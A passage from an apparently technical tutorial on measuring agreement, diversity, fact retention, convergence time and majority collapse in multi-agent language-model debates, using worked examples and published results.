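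The uncorrected entropy therefore seems the better choice for following one group across rounds, provided the number of readable answers stays the same. Pairwise disagreement is safer when comparing groups of different sizes. If agents draw independently and uniformly from four options, pairwise disagreement averages 75% whether the group has three agents or fifty. Another option is *rarefaction*, repeatedly drawing random subsets of the larger group that match the size of the smaller one and averaging the results.

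All of this assumes that answers are independent, so strictly speaking it applies only to Round 0. Measuring the spread in later rounds requires repeated discussions and a no-peer control, as measuring flip rates does.

### Averaging over questions or pooling them

To summarize an experiment with many questions, researchers usually calculate the entropy of the answers to each question and average the results. In the log, this average falls from 1.17 bits in Round 0 to 0.36 bits in Round 3.

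Calculating a single entropy over all the pooled answers gives 2.17 bits in Round 0 and 1.36 bits in Round 3. Both values are exactly 1 bit higher than the averages because the two questions have no answers in common, so the pooled figure includes the 1 bit needed to identify which question an answer belongs to. If every group became unanimous on each of a thousand questions, and the agreed answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, the average entropy would be 0 and the pooled entropy would be 2 bits. Pooled entropy can show whether agents favor certain letters, but it doesn't measure agreement within a discussion.

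Averages also depend on how many questions had any disagreement at the start. As with conformity rates, it helps to report the average for those questions as well as for all questions.

### Open answers

To calculate entropy, answers to an open question must first be sorted into categories. The simplest way is to have a judge model give each reply a *stance label*, such as YES or NO, but this forces mixed opinions into one category. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. In one of its discussions, about whether a woman is wrong to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport, an agent ends by saying that it is "more in the middle now". Its reply must still be labelled YES or NO, so entropy may stay level or jump when an agent only becomes less sure.

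A second approach is to group replies by meaning. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty measures for language models, the standard method treats two replies as equivalent if each entails the other, then calculates the entropy over the resulting clusters. The result is called *semantic entropy*. The original version weights each cluster by the probability the model assigned to its replies, while a discrete version counts the replies in each cluster. Researchers developed the method for repeated replies from one model, but the discrete version can also be applied to the replies of five agents in one round.

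Clusters of this kind make sense only if two replies that are each equivalent to a third are also equivalent to each other, as *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) requires in its definition. A model that judges entailment may break this rule by matching reply X with Y and Y with Z, but not X with Z. If the program compares each new reply with the first member of each cluster, starting with Y puts all three replies in one cluster (0 bits), while starting with X leaves Z on its own (0.92 bits). Shuffling the replies several times shows how much the order matters. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found a separate problem, that discrete semantic entropy was too low at the small sample sizes people use in practice, which McCabe and Huang put at about ten.

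*Embeddings* avoid categories altogether. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The average distance between pairs of texts is then the counterpart of pairwise disagreement. The *Vendi Score* is the counterpart of the effective number of answers:

$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all the texts, divided by the number of texts. If identical answers have similarity 1 and different ones 0, the eigenvalues are simply the shares of the answers. Round 0 of Question 1 would then score 2.59, as in the table above. With embeddings, similarities usually lie in between, and two texts with a similarity of 0.8 count as 1.38 texts.

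It helps to remove conversational filler before embedding replies, because phrases such as "I agree with your point" can make discussions look more uniform than they are. For this reason, Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, had a model extract the separate opinions from each reply before comparing single replies, interviews and group discussions. Yao used average pairwise distance as the main measure because it doesn't depend on the number of opinions, and applied rarefaction to the Vendi Score and the number of clusters. Sampling noise was still considerable. When Yao randomly split the opinions from a single setting in half, about 30% of the clusters in one half had no close match in the other.

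Chen and colleagues checked embedding measures against human judgment. Five doctoral students in AI compared sets of research proposals two at a time, and the set they judged more diverse had the higher Vendi Score in 87% of cases. However, the score's value depends on the embedding model. The most diverse of the five settings scored 8.08 with one model and 5.85 with another, though the ranking of the settings hardly changed.

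Embeddings also tend to reflect vocabulary more than conclusions. In the medical discussions studied in *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026), pairs of agents that had chosen different answers still scored between 0.83 and 0.95 out of 1 on a measure based mainly on embeddings. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave the same pairs only two or three points out of five. Stance labels or clusters are better for determining whether agents reached different conclusions.

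### One discussion or many

Diversity within a discussion can disappear while diversity across repeated discussions remains. Suppose a group discusses the same question ten times and always reaches a unanimous answer, five times P and five times Q. The entropy at the end of each discussion is 0, but the entropy of the ten group answers is 1 bit. If the group instead always ends with three agents for P and two for Q, the entropy within each discussion is 0.97 bits, but the group's answer never varies.

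Someone who runs a system many times to collect ideas cares mostly about diversity across runs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, measured this with two models on four sets of creative tasks. Five agents debated each task for two rounds and a judge picked the best reply, and this procedure was repeated 15 times per task. Compared with picking the best of five replies without debate, debate lowered the Vendi Score of the 15 outputs in seven of eight comparisons and left it unchanged in the eighth. The drops were small, mostly below 0.1, and the largest was from 2.66 to 2.44. Quality scores rose in all eight comparisons.

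A loss of diversity within discussions does not always reduce diversity across them, although Nguyen and colleagues argue that it must. In the example with P and Q, each discussion could start out split and end unanimous without making the ten group answers any less varied. De Marzo and colleagues observed something similar in real models, when groups with the same initial split ended up nearly unanimous on opposite sides.

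The two kinds of diversity may still be linked in practice. Nguyen and colleagues gave each agent a fixed way of thinking, such as logical or emotional, and showed it only the two replies least like its own. The score across runs rose in all eight comparisons, in one case from 2.44 to 3.51. This fits the link but doesn't prove it, since the different instructions alone could have made the outputs more varied.

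Chen and colleagues found that diversity within a session and diversity across sessions can move in opposite directions. Their groups discussed a research topic, and each session ended with one written proposal. Within a session, the average distance between ideas rose from round to round, while the center of the group's ideas moved less and less. The agents apparently settled on a direction and then developed it in different ways. Across sessions, however, the finished proposals became less diverse under some ways of organizing the group. The 50 proposals per topic had a Vendi Score of 8.08 when the agents played early-career researchers of equal rank, but only 4.65 when they played experts from different fields. Increasing the group size from three to seven agents raised the score only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

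The rise occurred between rounds of the same session, while the contraction appeared in a comparison of groups organized in different ways. Chen and colleagues attribute the contraction to expertise combined with hierarchy, but their figures only partly support this explanation. Groups led by a senior expert scored 6.93, higher than the 5.57 scored by groups with no assigned roles.

### Which facts survive

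Agents may agree more while basing their agreement on less information. Wan and colleagues tested this with 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question. They broke each story into short factual statements and marked those that could affect the answer as critical. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned stance, wrote an opening post and revised it over three rounds. After each round, GPT-5 extracted the facts and the stance from every post.

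Stance entropy fell steadily over the rounds, and so did the number of facts. The table shows the share of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned when all agents could read one another:

| Model and stories | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, news | 100% | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1, dilemmas | 100% | 79% | 60% | 47% |
| Gemini 3, news | 100% | 85% | 73% | 65% |
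| Qwen 3.5, news | 100% | 92% | 80% | 72% |

A model can also lose facts by rewriting a post several times without any discussion. Wan and colleagues therefore ran a control without peers. GPT-4.1's retention of critical facts from the news stories fell by 19.2 points in the control and 67.8 points in the discussion, so reading peers' posts evidently made the loss much worse.

The prompts explain part of the loss. The opening prompt told agents to mention all their facts. Later prompts showed each agent its own and its peers' previous posts, but not the original list, and asked for a single paragraph, so a fact that every agent left out of one round was permanently lost. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 wrote the shortest summaries, averaging 87 words compared with 146 for Gemini 3, which may be one reason it lost the most facts. An agent that keeps access to its source documents would probably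 lose fewer.

Wan and colleagues also report how well each agent preserved its own facts. These figures are even lower, at 14.5% for GPT-4.1 on news in Round 3, but the measure penalizes agents for learning from others. It divides the number of facts an agent kept by the number that were in either its original set or its new post, so an agent that kept all four of its facts and picked up four more from its peers would score 50%. The group-level figures in the table don't have this problem, because the agents together start with every fact.

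The fall in stance entropy isn't entirely due to persuasion either. The experimenters had assigned the initial stances, and in 59% to 76% of cases the final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly, so some agents may have returned to the model's usual opinion. When the prompt told agents to be stubborn, stance entropy stayed much higher, but about as many facts disappeared as before. A study of deliberation therefore has to measure both the diversity of stances and the loss of facts.

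### Agreement on the answer, disagreement on the reasons

Agents that give the same answer may have different reasons for it. In an example from Wang and Yang, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat, so the entropy of their answers is 0, but they explain the drug's effect by three incompatible mechanisms.

To measure such cases, Wang and Yang take only the agents that chose the majority answer and split their reasoning into steps. For each step, they find the closest step in another agent's reasoning. They then calculate how similar the texts are and how often a separate model finds a contradiction. Three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answered about 500 questions from each of two medical benchmarks, alone and after one round of debate:

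| | MedQA, alone | MedQA, after debate | MedThink-Bench, alone | MedThink-Bench, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory steps | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Similarity of reasoning | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| Questions without a majority | 0.4% | 15.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

After debate, agents that agreed contradicted each other less, but their reasoning was also slightly less similar. Wang and Yang suggest that agents delete disputed steps without replacing them with shared ones. On MedQA, the overall alignment of their reasoning was not clearly different from that of agents that never communicated. It was somewhat lower on MedThink-Bench, which has more answer options.

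The last row affects how to interpret the first, because the comparison leaves out questions without a majority. These are probably the hard questions on which agents contradict each other most. If every step on them counted as contradictory, the rates after debate would be 18.2% and 18.8%, higher than without debate, so leaving them out could account for the entire apparent drop in contradictions. The lower alignment on MedThink-Bench doesn't depend on leaving them out in this way, because including them with very low scores would only lower it further.

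The last row is also surprising because debate usually draws answers together. With three agents, no majority means that all three gave different answers, which is the highest possible entropy (1.58 bits). Some of these cases may not be real disagreements. Wang and Yang report that majority votes after debate were right on 84.2% of the 500 MedQA questions, or 421, but only 424 questions had a majority. If the other 76 counted as wrong, the groups must have been right on all but three of the 424 with a majority, which is hard to believe when votes without debate were right only 83.8% of the time. Either the accuracy score breaks ties in some way, or the program failed to read some of the answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, only 2% of questions lacked a majority after debate, which also suggests that the problem has to do with how one model writes its replies.

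## Measuring how long agreement takes

A group's *convergence time* is the number of rounds until it meets a stated criterion of agreement. The same discussion can be quick by one criterion and unfinished by another. In the invented log, five common criteria give these times:

| Criterion | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half give the same answer | Round 0 | Round 0 |
| At least 80% give the same answer | Round 2 | Round 2 |
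| Answer entropy below 0.8 bits | Round 2 | Round 2 |
| All give the same answer | Round 3 | not by Round 3 |
| A round passes without a flip | not by Round 3 | Round 3 |

By the 80% rule, agreement takes equally long on both questions. The agents become unanimous only on Question 1, when C flips in the last round, so the log doesn't show whether the agreement would have lasted. The answers to Question 2 have settled by Round 3, although E still disagrees. A simple majority is a poor criterion here, because both groups have one in Round 0 and abandon it in Round 1. With five agents, the entropy rule is equivalent to the 80% rule, because entropy falls below 0.8 bits only when at least four agents agree.

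The choice of criterion also affects results in real experiments. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents repeatedly tried to coordinate on a shared convention. The median run fell to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs reached a single one. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that 62.0% of chat-model groups held identical answers in at least one round, but 86.0% agreed when the experimenters asked every agent for a final answer.

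Some experiments loosen the criterion for agreement at the end of the run. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three normally had to declare the same value in the same round. At the ten-round limit, they also counted as agreeing if their last messages contained the same value. Under this combined rule, 1,241 of 1,244 groups converged.

Unanimity is also sensitive to extraction errors. If the program has an independent 3% chance of misreading each reply, five agents that all agree will look unanimous about 86% of the time, and 36 agents only about 33% of the time. Such errors usually make the measured convergence time too long.

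### What counts as a round

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debate MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects. The groups became unanimous after 1.36 to 1.81 rounds on average, depending on the subject. These averages count the solo answers as round 1, so the groups exchanged answers less than once on average before agreeing.

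When agents speak in turn, they can influence one another within the first round. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a Claude and a GPT model judged moral dilemmas this way. Nearly 90% of their debates ended after one round when Claude spoke first, but only 40% when GPT did. The second speaker had already read the first speaker's verdict, so these percentages partly reflect how readily each model conforms. If the models had answered simultaneously, they would have reached any first-round agreement independently. Some protocols alternate between simultaneous and sequential phases, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), so it helps to log the order of messages as well as the round number.

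Rounds also differ in length. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, report that three models converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on grade-school arithmetic, 2.3 on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU and 4.1 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A round lasts until its slowest model finishes, which took an average of 15.2 seconds on arithmetic and 370.6 on AIME. Multiplying these averages gives about 30 seconds for arithmetic and 25 minutes for AIME, which is about fifty times as long for twice as many rounds.

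The table with these averages omits the criterion for convergence and what happened to groups that never agreed. By default, Ruan and colleagues' system requires two of three agents to give the same answer in two consecutive rounds. If the averages use this rule, 2.0 is the lowest possible value and the arithmetic groups agreed immediately. The default limit of five rounds would also have lowered the AIME average.

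### Discussions that end without agreement

The time to unanimity on Question 2 of the log is known only to be more than three rounds. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Dropping the question leaves an average of 3 rounds, from Question 1 alone. Recording it as 3 rounds gives the same average, which is too low. If E had given in at Round 9, for example, the average would have been 6.

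The bias can be severe when few groups finish. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), networks of 36 agents tried to agree on one of two colours within 50 rounds. Every agent earned something if they all agreed, but half earned more for red and half earned more for blue. Groups of open models agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games, so an average over the finished games would describe less than 8% of all games. ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 129 of 180 games, but never in one of the six conditions, where agents in tightly knit clusters could not send messages, so that condition has no average time.

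Jones and colleagues argue that a longer limit would have changed little, because most successful games ended within 30 rounds and unsuccessful games tended to be stuck. That seems reasonable overall but not for every model. All three successful games with Qwen 2.5 32B ended after Round 30, as did four of the ten with Llama 3 8B.

A *survival curve* uses the unfinished runs without guessing when they would have ended. It shows the share of groups that have not yet agreed by each round. The usual estimate, named after Kaplan and Meier, is

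$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_s}{n_s}\right),$$

where $n_s$ is the number of groups that enter round $s$ without having agreed, and $d_s$ is the number that agree in that round. Suppose ten groups disagree in Round 0. Two runs exhaust their budget after Round 2, and all the others end by Round 3:

| Round | Groups still disagreeing at the start | Agree in this round | Run ends without agreement | Not yet agreed |
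|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The last figure is 0.4 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.2. The median convergence time is two rounds, because the curve first falls to 50% or below at Round 2. Dropping the three unfinished groups would give an average of 1.57 rounds and make it look as if 86% of groups agreed by Round 2, when only 60% did. If an average is needed, the curve gives the mean time spent without agreement during the first three rounds, which is 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 rounds.

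The method assumes that the runs cut short would have continued like the others. If runs end because long arguments reach the token limit, the groups slowest to agree may drop out first, and the curve will fall too quickly.

Survival curves also show whether agreement gets harder to reach. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) followed panels of judge models that assessed 291 candidate answers. The share of unanimous panels rose from 39.5% before debate to 95.2%, 98.6% and 99.3% after one, two and three rounds. Assuming no unanimous panel later split, 162 of the 176 divided panels (92%) agreed in the first round, 10 of the remaining 14 in the second, and 2 of the remaining 4 in the third. The few panels still divided were probably the hard cases, so the first-round rate would be a poor guide to how long they would take to agree.

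A fixed round limit also affects some conditions more than others. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), agents developed shared names for things and counted as converged when they reached 0.95 on a consensus score. Two agents with three things to name took 16 rounds on average, while twenty agents with ten things took 4,572. A limit of 1,000 rounds would probably have stopped every run in the larger condition before it converged, but none in the smaller one.

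Medians are safer than averages when a few runs take extremely long. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied up to 150 agents that met in pairs and proposed words to each other. The population reached consensus when only one word remained. The paper reports medians and quartiles over 10 to 15 runs, and marks a time as a lower bound if any run failed to finish. As long as more than half of the runs finish, the median doesn't depend on how long the others would have taken.

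De Nobili and colleagues write that consensus is always reached, but their data contain an exception. At a temperature of 0.05, groups of 150 copies of Phi-3 failed to reach it within 175,000 pairwise meetings. (Higher temperatures slowed Llama-3.1-8B about fourfold and left Mistral-7B unaffected, while Phi-3 was slowest at the lowest temperature.)

### Agreement from the start and agreement that breaks

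Groups that agree in Round 0 have a convergence time of zero, even though their agents haven't influenced one another. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, this was true of 2,195 of the 4,158 groups. Combining the reported averages for the eight subjects gives about 0.56 exchanges per group. Among groups that disagreed at first and became unanimous before the final round, the average is about 1.3. Roughly 250 groups had not agreed by then, and counting each as at least three exchanges raises the average for all initially divided groups to at least 1.5. It seems best to report the share that agreed from the start separately and include only the other groups in the survival curve.

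Initially divided groups may come to agree without any communication. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, 94% to 99% of initially divided groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of discussion, compared with about 36% in the no-peer control. A survival curve for the discussion should therefore be shown alongside one for the control.

A curve based on first agreement can't show whether the agreement lasts. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) compared populations of two Qwen2.5 models in 72 matched settings. The 32-billion-parameter model reached consensus about 19 rounds sooner than the 14-billion one. They differed more after reaching consensus, when the smaller model repeatedly left it and the larger one hardly moved from it. Every setting with the larger model ended in stable consensus, and none with the smaller one did. The smaller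 model's answers had lower entropy at the moment of first consensus, so low entropy at that point did not indicate that the consensus would last.

Agreement was much more stable in *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), where agents judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Of 651 groups that agreed in the first round, 628 still agreed in the second and 625 in the fifth. In Wang and Yang's medical debates, many initial majorities disappeared after one round, though extraction failures may explain some of these cases. A log should therefore record the first agreement, every later break in agreement, the last flip and the final state.

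### How stopping rules affect the record

Many systems end a discussion as soon as the agents agree, so it is impossible to observe whether the agreement would have lasted. The system by Ruan and colleagues also cancels replies still in progress once enough agents agree, which systematically excludes answers from the slowest agents. For measurement, it is better to run every discussion to the same limit and apply the stopping rules afterwards. A pilot can help set the limit. *When Order Matters* (2026) tried 50 questions, found that unanimity levelled off by Round 4, and used four rounds in its main experiments.

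Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses a statistical test to decide when to stop. After each round $r$, a judge model scores the agreement among the agents' positions as $s_r$, between 0 and 1. Earlier discussions supply two probability distributions for such scores, $f_1$ for groups that have converged and $f_0$ for groups that haven't. The test adds up the evidence:

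$$\Lambda_R=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}.$$

For error rates of 5% in both directions, the discussion stops and counts as converged when $\Lambda_R$ reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94, or as not converging when it falls to −2.94. Otherwise it continues for up to eight rounds. In Morandi's worked example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the discussion immediately. With the same distributions, a first score of 0.60 adds only 0.90, so the discussion continues. If the next score is 0.75, it adds 2.86, which brings the total to 3.76, above the threshold.

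The error rates hold only if scores from different rounds are independent, given whether the group has converged. In a discussion they usually aren't, because agents often repeat themselves. Suppose nobody changes position and the judge gives 0.60 every round. After four rounds the total is about 3.6, and the test declares convergence even though the rounds after the first added no information. In Morandi's simulation of a milder form of the problem, the two error rates rose from about 1.5% and 1.7% to 6.5% and 7.2% as the correlation between successive scores rose from 0 to 0.6.

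Morandi then ran the test on real debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Here $f_1$ came from debates that ended with a correct answer and $f_0$ from debates that ended with a wrong one, so the test was really looking for signs of correctness. On grade-school arithmetic it stopped after 1.01 rounds on average, with 97.0% accuracy and about 4 model calls per question. Five fixed rounds took 15 calls and reached 99.0%. Four calls cover only one reply from each agent and one from the judge, so in nearly every case the agents apparently never read one another. A plain vote without a judge also reached 99.0%, with three calls. (With about 200 questions, these differences could be chance.)

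On MMLU, the test ran to the eight-round limit on 99.5% of questions, though the agents may have agreed sooner. In the calibration debates, the judge's average score was 0.95 when the final answer was wrong and 0.93 when it was right, so high agreement did not make the test stop. Stopping times from such a rule depend on the judge and its calibration as much as on the agents.

### How often early agreement is wrong

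Stopping at the first unanimous answer saves model calls, but the agents may agree on a wrong one. When Wang and colleagues applied this rule, 94.9% of the answers accepted before the final round were right in mathematics, but only 67.9% in law. Of the 1,963 questions on which agents disagreed at first, 14.2% had a unanimous wrong answer after one exchange and 23.9% after three. Including groups that agreed on a wrong answer from the start, 586 of the 4,158 discussions (14.1%) ended with a unanimous wrong answer.

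Wang and colleagues propose *conformal stopping* as an alternative. Each agent gives a probability for every option, and the program averages them. On half of the questions, whose answers are known, it finds a cut-off that the correct option's average probability reaches about 95% of the time. On a new question it keeps every option above the cut-off, and it stops when only one is left. If several are still left after the last round, a person decides. The table compares the two rules in three subjects:

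| Subject | Unanimity: questions settled | Accuracy | Conformal: questions settled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.8% | 94.9% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| Engineering | 90.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 95.5% |
| Law | 87.7% | 67.9% | 6.2% | 90.0% |

Wang and colleagues point out that accuracy is higher because the rule leaves the doubtful questions to people, not because the models reason better. In law the rule settles so few questions that the 90.0% corresponds to about 27 right answers out of 30. The 95% guarantee is that the correct option will be among those kept in a round chosen in advance, not that a single remaining option will be correct. It doesn't cover stopping at the first round with one option left, because each extra round gives a wrong option another chance to be the only one.

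After the last round, the conformal rule still kept more than one option in 81.9% of the unanimous errors and 31.9% of the unanimous correct answers. A simple limit on the entropy of the averaged probabilities did almost as well, flagging 80.0% of the errors and 35.1% of the correct answers. So most of the benefit seems to come from checking how confident the agents are, which unanimity alone does not measure.

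### Speed and accuracy

Groups that agree quickly are right more often, but largely because easy questions produce quick agreement. In Wang and colleagues' data, about 5% of the groups that agreed from the start ended up unanimously wrong, compared with 23.9% of those that disagreed at first. Making a group agree sooner would not necessarily improve its answers. Ruan and colleagues varied the number of consecutive rounds in which a majority had to support an answer before their system accepted it. On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy was 85% with one round and about 98% with two, three or four.

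More rounds don't reliably remove errors either. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, about 5% of the early agreements were wrong in both the first and fifth rounds. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that the share of questions with unanimous wrong answers was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after three rounds of discussion than in the no-peer control. In the invented log, the only group that becomes unanimous agrees on a wrong answer.

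## From individual flips to the group's decision

A group that decides by vote can lose several correct answers without changing its decision, or change its decision because of one flip. Only three of the six flips in the invented log affected the group's decision. On Question 2, A's move to S in Round 1 gave S the majority, and C's later move added to it. On Question 1, Q overtook P in Round 1 because B moved from P to Q and E moved from R to Q. If E had stayed with R, P and Q would have tied with two votes each, and a program that breaks ties alphabetically would have returned P. The group's error therefore depended on E's flip, although E was wrong both before and after it. A and C left P later, when Q already had three votes.

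### The two-by-two table

Li and colleagues classify each question by whether the group's majority was right in Round 0 and whether it was right in the last round. A *collapse* is a change from a right majority to a wrong one, and a *group correction* is the reverse. The 200 questions from the earlier GLM-4.6 example divide as follows:

| | Final majority correct | Final majority wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
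| Initial majority correct | 146 preserved | 6 collapses | 152 |
| Initial majority wrong | 5 corrections | 43 unrepaired | 48 |
| Total | 151 | 49 | 200 |

Write $a$ for the number of preserved majorities, $C$ for collapses, $K$ for corrections and $n$ for questions. Initial accuracy is $(a+C)/n$ and final accuracy is $(a+K)/n$, so

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{final}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{initial}}=\frac{K-C}{n}=\frac{5-6}{200}=-0.5\text{ points}.$$

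The collapse rate is 6/152, or 3.9%, and the correction rate is 5/48, or 10.4%. The correction rate is 2.6 times the collapse rate, short of the 3.2 needed for accuracy to rise.

The equation holds only if every group has a majority at both points. In a follow-up experiment, Li and colleagues counted ties as undecided. Groups of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, had 72 collapses and 22 corrections on 1,324 hard mathematics problems, which would be a net loss of 50 problems. But accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.4%, a gain of 41 problems. The difference of 91 must come from the 207 groups that had no majority at the start. A table that includes undecided groups therefore needs a third row and a third column for them.

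### How often majorities collapse, and when

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues ran 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions, each among three copies of the same model, and recorded 253 collapses. Three small models, Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, accounted for 248 of them and lost between 5.1% and 10.2% of their correct majorities.

The *onset round* of a collapse is the first round in which the majority goes from right to wrong. For Question 1 of the invented log, it is Round 1. Of the 253 collapses, 149 (58.9%) began in Round 1, 47 in Round 2 and 57 in Round 3. These figures cover only debates that ended wrong, which excludes any majority that went wrong in Round 1 but recovered by Round 3, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an early switch to a wrong answer is to last.

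The number of revisions is a poor guide to the number of collapses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised about equally often, yet Llama's collapse rate was four times as high. That ratio is very uncertain because Sonnet's rate comes from two collapses among 93 correct majorities, and its 95% interval (0.6% to 7.5%) overlaps Llama's (6.9% to 10.3%). Part of the difference may come from the groups' first answers. Sonnet groups were right at first on 77.5% of their questions and Llama groups on 50.7%, so a larger share of Sonnet's correct majorities were probably unanimous. Overturning a unanimous group of three takes at least two changed votes, while overturning a two-to-one majority can take only one.

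### Replaying an intervention

If most collapses begin early, stopping the discussion seems an obvious remedy. Li and colleagues tested this without running the models again. To *freeze* a debate, they replace its final majority with the initial one, which is already in the log. Freezing prevents a collapse if the initial majority was right and the final one wrong, and it loses a correction in the opposite case. The score is

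$$U=w_C\times\text{collapses prevented}-w_K\times\text{corrections lost},$$

where the weights $w_C$ and $w_K$ express how much each outcome matters. With equal weights, dividing $U$ by the number of debates gives the change in accuracy.

Freezing all 6,525 debates among the locally run models prevents 251 collapses but loses 804 corrections, a net loss of 553 right answers. Counting only collapses would make freezing look like a complete success. The table breaks down the published counts by model. Its last column gives the break-even weight, which is how many times worse than a lost correction a collapse must be for freezing to do as much good as harm.

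| Model | Debates | Collapses prevented | Corrections lost | Change in accuracy | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,003 | 86 | 98 | −0.6 points | 1.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2,161 | 112 | 174 | −2.9 points | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,161 | 50 | 461 | −19.0 points | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 200 | 3 | 71 | −34.0 points | 23.7 |
| All | 6,525 | 251 | 804 | −8.5 points | 3.2 |

If a collapse counts twice as much as a lost correction, freezing every group does more harm than good, because it prevents 251 collapses but loses 804 corrections. If a collapse counts four times as much, freezing does more good than harm. The pooled break-even weight is 3.2, but this figure doesn't describe any of the models well. At a weight of two, for example, freezing is worthwhile for the Llama and Phi groups but not for the Qwen groups. Li and colleagues recommend fixing the weights before choosing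 a rule, because almost any intervention can be justified afterwards by picking a suitable weight.

Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 28% to 62% during discussion, a jump large enough to justify checking how the program read the initial answers.

A more selective rule freezes a debate only if the majority changes in Round 1. On a separate set of 1,255 debates, it prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections, for a gain of 1.4 points (95% interval −0.5 to 3.3). But every collapse in this set comes from the four Qwen runs in which the parser often extracted an answer letter from unfinished reasoning. On the other 456 debates, the rule prevented no collapses and lost seven corrections. The gain may therefore be largely due to how the parser extracted answers.

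Li and colleagues also trained a classifier to freeze debates among models that readily gave in to counterarguments. They chose its threshold on three models and tested it on the fourth. No threshold that froze any debates improved accuracy on the first three models, so the threshold they selected froze none.

Selective rules fail because early disagreement precedes both collapses and corrections. Hao and colleagues had the same problem when they intervened with new model calls. They gave a prompt encouraging independence to the 20% of GPT-4o agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer. The prompt reduced harmful adoptions by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. In a separate test, they used the correct answers, which a real system doesn't have, to restrict the intervention to agents that had started out right and kept their answers when alone.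 Accuracy rose by 14.6 points among those at highest risk of being misled.

Replay works for freezing because the log already contains the alternative outcome. An intervention that changes what agents read, such as hiding one peer's message, would change their later replies, so it requires a new run.

### Discussion against a plain vote

Freezing every debate amounts to voting on the Round 0 answers, so the replay implies that discussion beat voting by 8.5 points in those debates. Some of the 804 corrections may be initial ties that the alphabetical rule had scored as wrong. Choi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Debate or Vote*. With five copies of Llama-3.1-8B, voting averaged 72.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for the best form of debate. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting led by about three points.

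With Qwen, the vote's overall lead over debate came entirely from two of the seven benchmarks. The vote scored 99.0% on simple arithmetic and 94.0% on school mathematics, compared with 76.0% and 88.7% after two rounds of fully connected debate. On the other five benchmarks, debate was slightly ahead, averaging 70.3% against 69.1% for the vote. With Llama, the vote led on those five as well, by 1.4 points.

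The arithmetic result looks suspicious. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% right, but the published accuracies by round begin at 54.0%, evidently measured after the first exchange. It would be odd for agents to get so much worse at arithmetic after reading mostly correct solutions. Choi and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens and required the answer at the very end, so the program may have counted some unfinished replies as wrong.

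They show that the result depends on how answers are extracted. With their parser, Qwen scored 94.0% on school mathematics by vote and 88.7% after debate. With an older script from Du and colleagues, the scores were 67.0% and 75.3%. Changing the extraction method therefore moved debate from five points behind voting to eight points ahead, which may partly explain why Du and colleagues found debate superior.

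*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared a two-round debate among three agents with a vote over five independent answers. Replies were limited to 4,096 tokens, and a separate model checked the answers. Averaged over seven text benchmarks, debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher than voting for four of the five models and 0.2 points lower for the fifth. The five included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for which Choi and colleagues had found that voting scored higher. The difference between discussion and voting seems to be small when replies can be long enough, and discussion uses more tokens.

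### Discussion against private revision

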